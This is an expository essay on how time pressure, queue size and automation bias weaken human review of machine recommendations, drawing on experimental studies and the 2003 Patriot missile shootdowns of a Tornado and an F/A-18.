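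Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 military cadets and officers had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes. They report that the time limit had no effect on how often participants attacked. This is weak evidence that rushing did no harm, because wrong attacks and wrong refusals could both have increased and cancelled out in the total. Participants also rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100, and the average was slightly lower with 4 seconds (71) than with 15 (73). AI support lowered it more, from 75 to 69. These drops are small, but they matter if the purpose of human approval is to make someone accountable.

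Among specialists, time pressure can change the size of errors more than their number. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then with AI predictions two weeks later. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The countdown raised average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure completely.

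Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts started on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing, then followed a mistaken AI prediction to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. But the average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 percentage points compared with 19. The 38 cases are too few to rule out a difference in frequency. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many where the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors.

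Relying more on an automated aid can sometimes improve decisions. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports a study by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure followed the aid and did as well as it would have done alone, or better. If the aim is the largest number of correct decisions, hurrying such people could help. But an approval gate is meant to catch dangerous proposals, and when these are rare, a reviewer can be right almost every time without catching any.

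People also decide faster when the machine agrees with them, even without a deadline. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and then chose again. The second choice took about half as long when the AI agreed with the first. A short review time in an approval log may therefore mean either that the reviewer had already reached the same conclusion or that she never considered the question.

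### What a growing queue does to review time

Outside the laboratory, the size of the queue often sets the limit. The average time available for each item is:

time per item = reviewers × working seconds ÷ items

Suppose ten reviewers each spend six hours a day reviewing, and together they receive 1,800 items a day. They have an average of 120 seconds for each item. If the volume rises tenfold to 18,000 and nobody joins the team, that average falls to 12 seconds.

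On the invented curve with good evidence, this cuts the catch rate from 91% to about 55%. If 1 item in 100 is bad, the team used to face 18 bad items a day and miss one or two. It now faces 180 and misses about 80. Misses have grown about fiftyfold on ten times the volume, because there are more bad items and each is more likely to get through. At a 5% false stop rate, the team also wrongly stops about 890 sound items a day, up from 89, and somebody has to sort those out.

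The same formula gives the number of reviewers required. To keep 120 seconds per item, the organisation would need 100 reviewers. If it accepts a catch rate of 80%, which takes 21 seconds per item on this curve, it would need 18. Working seconds should exclude breaks, meetings and time spent loading files, or the result will be too optimistic.

Reviewers can also have much less time per item at busy hours than the daily average. If half of the 18,000 items arrive in one hour and need an answer within that hour, the ten reviewers have four seconds for each. On the invented curve, they would catch about 9% of the bad items.

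A team with a backlog can sometimes catch more bad items by reviewing fewer items for longer. Suppose it takes 15 seconds just to open an item and understand the request. Spending 12 seconds on every item would then be no better than guessing. Reviewing a third of the items for 36 seconds each, and letting the rest through unread, takes the same total time and would catch about 28% of all the bad ones. That is still a poor result, but the organisation would at least know which items nobody had checked.

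Reviewers may spend even less time than the formula allows. Heitz explains that people who want to maximise their rate of correct answers should decide faster when the next task follows immediately, even if they make more errors, and in experiments many do. A reviewer with a long queue is in that position, especially if her employer counts completed items.

### Measuring the time needed for a particular task

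An organisation is unlikely to find a published figure for review time that it can copy. Studies of people working with AI often set no time limit for the task, according to *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026). But the organisation can run an ordinary experiment to measure how its own reviewers' performance varies with review time.

It would start with past items whose correct answers experts have settled without time pressure, and add planted errors of the kinds it most wants to catch, including subtle ones. Reviewers would then judge the items on the screens they use at work, under several time limits. Heitz says that three limits are enough to describe the curve mathematically and that researchers often use five to eight. The limits should cover the range of times people take when nobody hurries them. For a task that usually takes a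 minute, the limits might be 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds.

At each time limit, the organisation counts how many planted errors reviewers stop and how many sound items they stop by mistake, then calculates d′. This takes a fair number of planted errors, since even with 100 at one limit and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Heitz recommends mixing the order of the limits so that practice doesn't distort the comparison. Since Swaroop and colleagues found that people stay fast after working against a clock, it may be safer to give different limits to different people.

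Another group should work with no time limit, to estimate how many errors reviewers can catch when they have as long as they need. If this group still misses half the errors, longer reviews won't fix the problem, and the organisation should change what the screen shows or who does the reviewing. If the group does well, the organisation can find the shortest time at which reviewers reach the target. It should check this time for its slower competent reviewers as well as for the average one.

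Asking reviewers whether they had enough time is a poor way to find out. In the study by Lu and colleagues, participants who said the clips were too short did not perform measurably worse than the others. Recording what reviewers examine is more useful. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) covers both how people searched X-ray images and how well they did. An insurer could log which pages of a file its doctors open, which would help to separate errors they never looked at from errors they saw but did not recognise.

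Reviewers who know they are being tested, and who see many errors among the items, will probably pay closer attention than usual. The experiment therefore estimates how long an alert reviewer needs. To find out whether reviewers catch the same share of errors in daily work, the organisation has to plant a few errors in the live queue, with a safeguard that stops any that reviewers approve from taking effect.

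## Why people accept what a machine recommends

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may approve a bad proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *Automation*, psychologist Linda Skitka's report to NASA on experiments she designed with Kathleen Mosier, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out.

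The developer would make an error of commission if she approved the command that deletes colleagues' branches. If the tool instead highlighted risky commands in red and she read only those, she would make an error of omission by letting through a dangerous command that wasn't highlighted.

### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable trust

*Complacency* means watching a machine too little because it seems to be working. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't cure it. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

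In *anchoring*, someone who sees an answer before forming her own tends to start from it and adjust. Adjusting takes effort, so she stops at the first plausible answer, which is often too close to the one she saw. The anchor can come from a machine, but also from a person or even a random number.

It is harder to separate automation bias from reasonable trust, because relying on an accurate machine is often sensible. *Deciding Fast and Slow* offers a formula that helps. Applied to a reviewer who must decide whether a proposal is sound, it is:

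odds that it is sound = (evidence ratio)^α × (machine ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The evidence ratio is how much more likely the facts in front of her are if the proposal is sound than if it is bad. The machine ratio is the same comparison for the machine's recommendation, and the prior odds are the odds she gave beforehand that the proposal was sound. If α, β and γ all equal 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs. If β is above 1, she gives the machine more weight than its accuracy justifies.

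For example, suppose a machine recommends 85% of sound proposals and 15% of bad ones, so the machine ratio is about 5.7. Before seeing any evidence, the reviewer thinks a proposal is equally likely to be sound or bad. The machine recommends this one, but the file contains evidence that is ten times likelier if the proposal is bad. If she weighs both correctly, she gets odds of 0.57, or a 36% chance that the proposal is sound, and refuses it. If β is 2, she gets odds of 3.2, or a 76% chance, and approves it. She also approves it if she never opens the file, because the recommendation alone gives an 85% chance that it is sound.

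A reviewer can therefore approve the same wrong recommendation either by giving the machine too much weight or by failing to look at anything else. The two problems have different remedies, and Skitka's experiments help show which is more common.

### The flight simulator experiments

In an experiment by Skitka, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching several gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced when to respond. Over 100 such events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

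Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35%, although they could have spotted each one by glancing at the gauges or map.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. As in the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, the new errors could not be seen from average accuracy alone.

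Students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, so overconfidence in its accuracy doesn't explain these results. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds. But they answered after the flights, so some may have been describing what they did rather than why they did it.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a partner didn't reduce either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they *must* check every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Only explaining the two kinds of error helped. Students who received the explanation followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training, but both groups missed just as many unannounced events.

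Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This may help somewhat, although the students who learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that training and instructions can't prevent the bias, but that doesn't rule out a partial reduction. The result for pairs is less relevant to the article's rule on biometric matches, because the rule requires two people to verify a match separately. Skitka's partners shared one screen, and one of them was also doing multiplication problems.

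To find out why people followed wrong instructions, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which their aircraft had an engine on fire. The computer indicated engine 1, while the gauges indicated engine 2. She varied the stated reliability of each source over 18 decisions. On average the students favoured neither source, and they mostly followed whichever was more reliable. A scenario about a car with an overheating engine gave the same average result.

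Skitka concluded that people in the simulator missed errors mostly because they hadn't checked the gauges, rather than because they had read and discounted them. A student with a written scenario has nothing else to do, though, so she may weigh evidence more calmly than someone flying a simulator.

Professional pilots make these errors too, as Mosier, Skitka and Heers found when they tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Even so, the results give organisations reason to doubt that requiring a signature will produce careful review. Pilots also tended to "remember"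 seeing signs that confirmed the automation's message when there had been none, so a reviewer's own account of what she checked may be unreliable.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

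| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same. A hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would see little difference between beginners and experts, even though the experts were more than twice as likely to rate an image correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

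The fall within each row overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from right suggestions helping radiologists. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Because the researchers made up the suggestions, the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how often a real product would mislead them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives a cleaner comparison because the same doctors read each brain scan with and without AI. It looked at cases where the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false marks. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced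 readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the study can't rule out an effect on experts, and the mammography results suggest there is one.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They were free to consult ChatGPT or ignore it, and about 70% consulted it. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions available to half the physicians, while the rest could get only error-free suggestions. The physicians with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

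Results from ordinary clinics are more reassuring, though they don't show whether doctors would catch a machine's mistakes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of a patient with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as strong evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the trial planted no errors, and if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion doctors would have reached alone, the notes would look alike even if some doctors accepted everything it wrote, including its rare mistakes.

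### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Most of these experiments are small, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task closer to military work. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

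Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching answers after receiving advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for people who knew a little more, then fell to 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it.

Switching can be reasonable. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice. The curve therefore shows who is most willing to follow a machine, but not whether they follow it too much.

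In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice and civilians in 9.0%. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, so the rates when the advice was wrong were roughly 8% and 18%.

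Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training may explain the difference, but they can't show it, and the civilians took the test three years earlier. They also report that both groups rejected *correct* advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make too little trust a much more common problem than too much. That figure is doubtful, because the number of rounds in the comparison is about what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were included. In that case, cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected its advice.

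Too little trust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected its combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. The cadets' rates of wrong switching were low, but they would probably be higher at an approval gate, where the reviewer usually sees the machine's answer first. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, an order that also limited overreliance in the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues.

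### Whether more time reduces the bias

*Deciding Fast and Slow* contains two experiments on this question, with different results. In the smaller one, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They also saw an AI's prediction. The researchers had trained them on 15 cases and told them the AI was 85% accurate. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so that it conflicted with the facts on the screen.

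Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Their disagreement with the other predictions stayed near 10% throughout, so the extra time didn't simply make them more contrary. The size of the gain from the additional 15 seconds is uncertain, with a statistical range of about 2 to 27 percentage points.

In the larger experiment, with 479 people, the researchers withheld three of the ten facts from the AI so that participants had information it lacked. One group had 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for cases where it was high. Another group had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The table covers the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong.

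| Group | Time for these cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure, confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

People with 25 seconds and no AI did far better than people with 25 seconds and a wrong AI prediction. Giving the extra time to the right cases recovered almost none of that loss. Also showing the AI's confidence recovered about a quarter of it, but no group saw the confidence without the extra time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Average accuracy over all cases was between 61% and 62% in every group.

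The type of error may explain why extra time helped in one experiment but not the other. A reversed prediction contradicted the facts the AI had used, so participants were likely to notice the error if they looked longer. When the AI made its own mistakes, some of the facts on the screen usually supported them, so participants could use the extra seconds to find reasons to agree.

Extra time reduces automation bias only if the reviewer uses it to look for evidence that would be different if the machine were wrong. For example, a doctor can spend ten minutes reading the software's reasons for refusing treatment without opening the test result that contradicts them. Her evidence ratio in the formula then stays at 1, so the machine's recommendation decides the case.

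Reviewers also need a practical way to check the output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as it becomes harder to verify an output independently. It adds that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. A forced wait gives reviewers time, but it doesn't help them know where to look or make the evidence easier to reach.

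### When deference is reasonable

A reviewer who is less accurate than a machine may do more harm than good by overruling it. In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with the model spent almost nine minutes on each case, so haste is unlikely to be the main reason they gained so little from it.

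Deferring to a machine that is rarely wrong can be reasonable, because a reviewer may add more errors than she corrects. Suppose a machine is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000. A reviewer who catches a share c of the errors and wrongly stops a share f of the sound proposals corrects 50c errors and adds 950f new ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, her review helps only if c is more than 19 times f. If she catches 60% of the errors, she must wrongly stop fewer than 3.2% of sound proposals, which is a demanding standard.

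The two mistakes a reviewer can make at an approval gate are usually not equally harmful. A developer who refuses a harmless command loses a minute, but one who approves the wrong deletion may destroy a week of other people's work. If passing a bad proposal does ten times as much harm as stopping a sound one, c need only be 1.9 times f.

Rational deference does not explain most of the errors in these experiments. Skitka's students followed the aid even though they knew their gauges were more reliable. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

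A machine's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to a particular case, because its errors may cluster in unusual cases. Suppose a machine is right in 99% of ordinary cases and 59% of unusual ones, and a tenth of all cases are unusual. It is right 95% of the time overall, but about four-fifths of its errors are in the unusual cases. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case should accept the machine's answer in ordinary cases and rely on her own judgement in unusual ones. Together they would be right about 97% of the time, better than either alone.

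The same review of imaging tools offers some evidence of this clustering in pathology. It describes an AI assistant that improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Answers are also hardest to verify in these cases, so reviewers are likely to defer most when deference is least justified. High accuracy on other cases may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

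The reviewer must still be able to tell which cases are unusual and judge them better than the machine. The machine's confidence rating is only a partial guide. In the larger experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, people working without AI were right in 61.8% of the cases where the AI was wrong with low confidence, but in only 29.8% of those where it was wrong with high confidence. Even a reviewer who ignored the machine would therefore have misjudged most of the high-confidence cases.

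## Patriot missile crews in 2003

In missile defence, the speed and distance of an approaching object limit how long people have to decide, whereas researchers set the time limit in the experiments described so far. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptor missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

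### The two modes

Patriot can fire with or without an operator's approval, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the system in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

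Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for a person to direct each step. Hawley thinks the mode's apparent success in that war made the Army complacent about relying on it.

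In 2003, two people in a van controlled a Patriot battery's engagements. They watched a screen that used symbols to show how the computer had classified the objects it was tracking.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

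As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a friend-or-foe signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they launched an interceptor. It hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

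The friend-or-foe check gave the crew little protection against the computer's mistake. The computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the board concluded that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the classification. By the time the symbol appeared, the lack of a reply gave the crew almost no new information. The crew also could not use it to distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, since neither would reply.

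The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had failed, most likely because it lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have stopped both kinds of reply.

The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The board thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

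The crew had about one minute to decide. The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have given the crew new radar data as well as time to think, whereas a doctor reviewing an insurance file sees the same pages however long the review takes. In the equation for the speed-accuracy trade-off, waiting would have raised L, the ceiling on accuracy.

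The board did not say how long a delay would have been enough, but it found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which discouraged them from waiting. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. Its investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

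### One minute or ten seconds

Some later accounts say the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, and advocates of a five-second minimum for lethal decisions have cited the case. The ten-second figure appears to come from Hawley (2007), *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on how the Army had dealt with human performance in the system. Hawley mentions the figure in passing, without a source, and is referring to the time available against ballistic missiles. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

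The board's figure of about one minute deserves more weight. Its members had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from British and American personnel, and they exchanged information with the US Army's investigators. They also gave the figure while discussing this particular decision. Their finding about reclassification also fits a minute better, since under ten seconds gives a descending aircraft little time to change its path noticeably.

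The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) also gives 60 seconds, but the newspaper published it the day after the board's findings came out and probably took the number from them, so the article is weak independent confirmation.

Hawley's figure may still have some basis, because he had read classified reports on the shootdowns. The crew may have had a minute available but used less than ten seconds of it. Neither source states how long they took, and Hawley's 2017 account does not repeat the shorter figure.

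It is also unclear whether the crew had to approve the launch or could only prevent it. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as deciding to fire, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew could use the minute only to stop a launch.

### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the Tornado's loss, some units put their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch.

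On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, radar interference caused the Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer handling the engagement at the battalion's command centre, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to home in on, the interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft.

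Standby served as a makeshift approval step, but the order to prepare to fire was also the order to fire. More time would have helped the tactical director only if he had used it to find out what his order would do.

Other accounts of the launch differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports on a summary by Central Command. According to the summary, one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the command centre accepted the error. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, which found that the operator approved Patriot's recommendation without independently examining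 the information he had.

In Hawley's account, nobody meant to fire at that moment, while in the others somebody did. Investigators may have treated the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire, which would partly reconcile the accounts. Hawley gives the most detail about why the launch happened, and he had led the Army's study of the human factors involved, but the published accounts do not settle whether anyone meant to fire.

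The second battery's report was weaker evidence than it appeared. If a report is ten times as likely when a missile is there as when none is, two independent reports multiply the odds of a missile by 100. But if the same interference could have caused both reports, together they should raise the odds by little more than a factor of ten. Similarly, when two reviewers see the product of the same fault, the second reviewer's agreement increases confidence but adds little evidence.

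An Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Aborting in flight was a control that his commanders had improvised. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that the personnel involved would not face discipline.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that authorisation, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction was never tested because no more missiles came for Patriot to shoot at.

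### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1.

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. To calculate what share of false alarms the crews caught, we would also need to know how many they correctly ignored. There may have been many. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery, found evidence that other friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming threats.

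With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate computer can produce mostly false alarms. The table uses invented error rates, and assumes that the computer recognises all nine missiles but mistakes a small share of the 41,000 flights for missiles.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
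| 1% | 410 | 2% |

A computer that classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly would still be wrong in about four out of five alarms. A crew that knew only that figure would trust the alarms far too much.

In a heavy missile attack, by contrast, most alarms would be real. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited such an attack but were a poor match for conditions in Iraq. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not have known the final ratio so early in the invasion. Crew members could still have known that many coalition aircraft were flying nearby, but the Army had not trained them to treat false alarms as likely.

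### Training, trust and vigilance

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment.

Hawley argued that people are poor at watching an automated system when nothing happens for long periods. When an alarm sounds, they first have to work out what is happening, like a driver taking over from an automated car. If a crew needs 20 seconds for this, a one-minute limit leaves 40 seconds for the decision, and a ten-second limit leaves none.

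He also blamed training and staffing. After the 1991 war the Army reduced crews' training and experience, even though tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Operators' training did not include information about these faults. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often assigned inexperienced people to the posts that controlled engagements. An Army board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training.

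Hawley regarded the result as automation bias, but he put most of the responsibility on the people who designed the system, wrote its procedures and trained its crews. He had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. An investigator who read it after the shootdowns told him he had predicted everything that went wrong.

This persuasively explains why crews trusted Patriot, but two shootdowns are not enough to establish how much each cause contributed. Poor vigilance in particular explains little about the Tornado. The crew that shot it down noticed the symbol, and the friend-or-foe check took place before they fired. A more alert crew with the same training and isolation, and no reply to that check, might well have fired too.

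The Defense Science Board gave more weight to equipment. It found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air defence units could not reliably share what they saw. These findings are compatible with Hawley's. Better training could teach a crew to doubt the symbol, but they would still need other evidence to check it against.

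### The case for firing quickly

Patriot also accomplished its mission. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credits it with destroying all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, but agreed that none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Because commanders feared chemical warheads, they wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude, which left crews less time.

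Hawley himself accepts that some attacks require a high degree of automation. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who insist on examining each one may be overwhelmed, and their hesitation can kill people just as a wrong launch can.

How much risk of hitting a friendly aircraft is acceptable depends on what the suspected missile could do. The middle row of the table has 41 false alarms and nine real ones. If a crew had to fire at every alarm or at none, firing would be better only if letting a missile through did more than about 4.6 times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A chemical warhead heading for a crowded camp could easily do that much harm. An anti-radiation missile aimed at one battery might not, although it is hard to ask the soldiers at that battery to accept the risk.

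Crews can also wait briefly before firing, which is worthwhile if the track is likely to become clearer while interception is still possible. The finding about reclassification suggests this was true of the Tornado, but it may not be true of a ballistic missile detected late.

Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study, recommends "tactical patience", which means accepting more risk to a machine to identify a threat properly. According to Brookings, this could include letting a platform move closer for a better look. The idea suits an uncrewed vehicle better than a Patriot battery, where waiting puts the crew in danger.

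### What the Army changed

By December 2004 the Army had begun adding satellite radio links between battalions and higher headquarters, and software to classify objects better. The links addressed the crew's isolation in the Tornado case, and the software addressed the computer's error.

The Army later replaced the improvised standby measure with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly consent to an engagement before the system can fire (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This restored the separation between preparing to fire and deciding to fire, which the standby measure had removed.

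Crews also began to train on incidents like those of 2003 and to query the computer about its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that the Army still moved people out of these jobs before they became proficient.

An Army manual cited by Brookings now requires manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire, for aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles. Operators may use manual or automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically use automatic. The requirement for manual mode protects a friendly aircraft only if the computer has recognised it as an aircraft. In 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile before hitting the F/A-18, so the requirement by itself would not have applied in either case.

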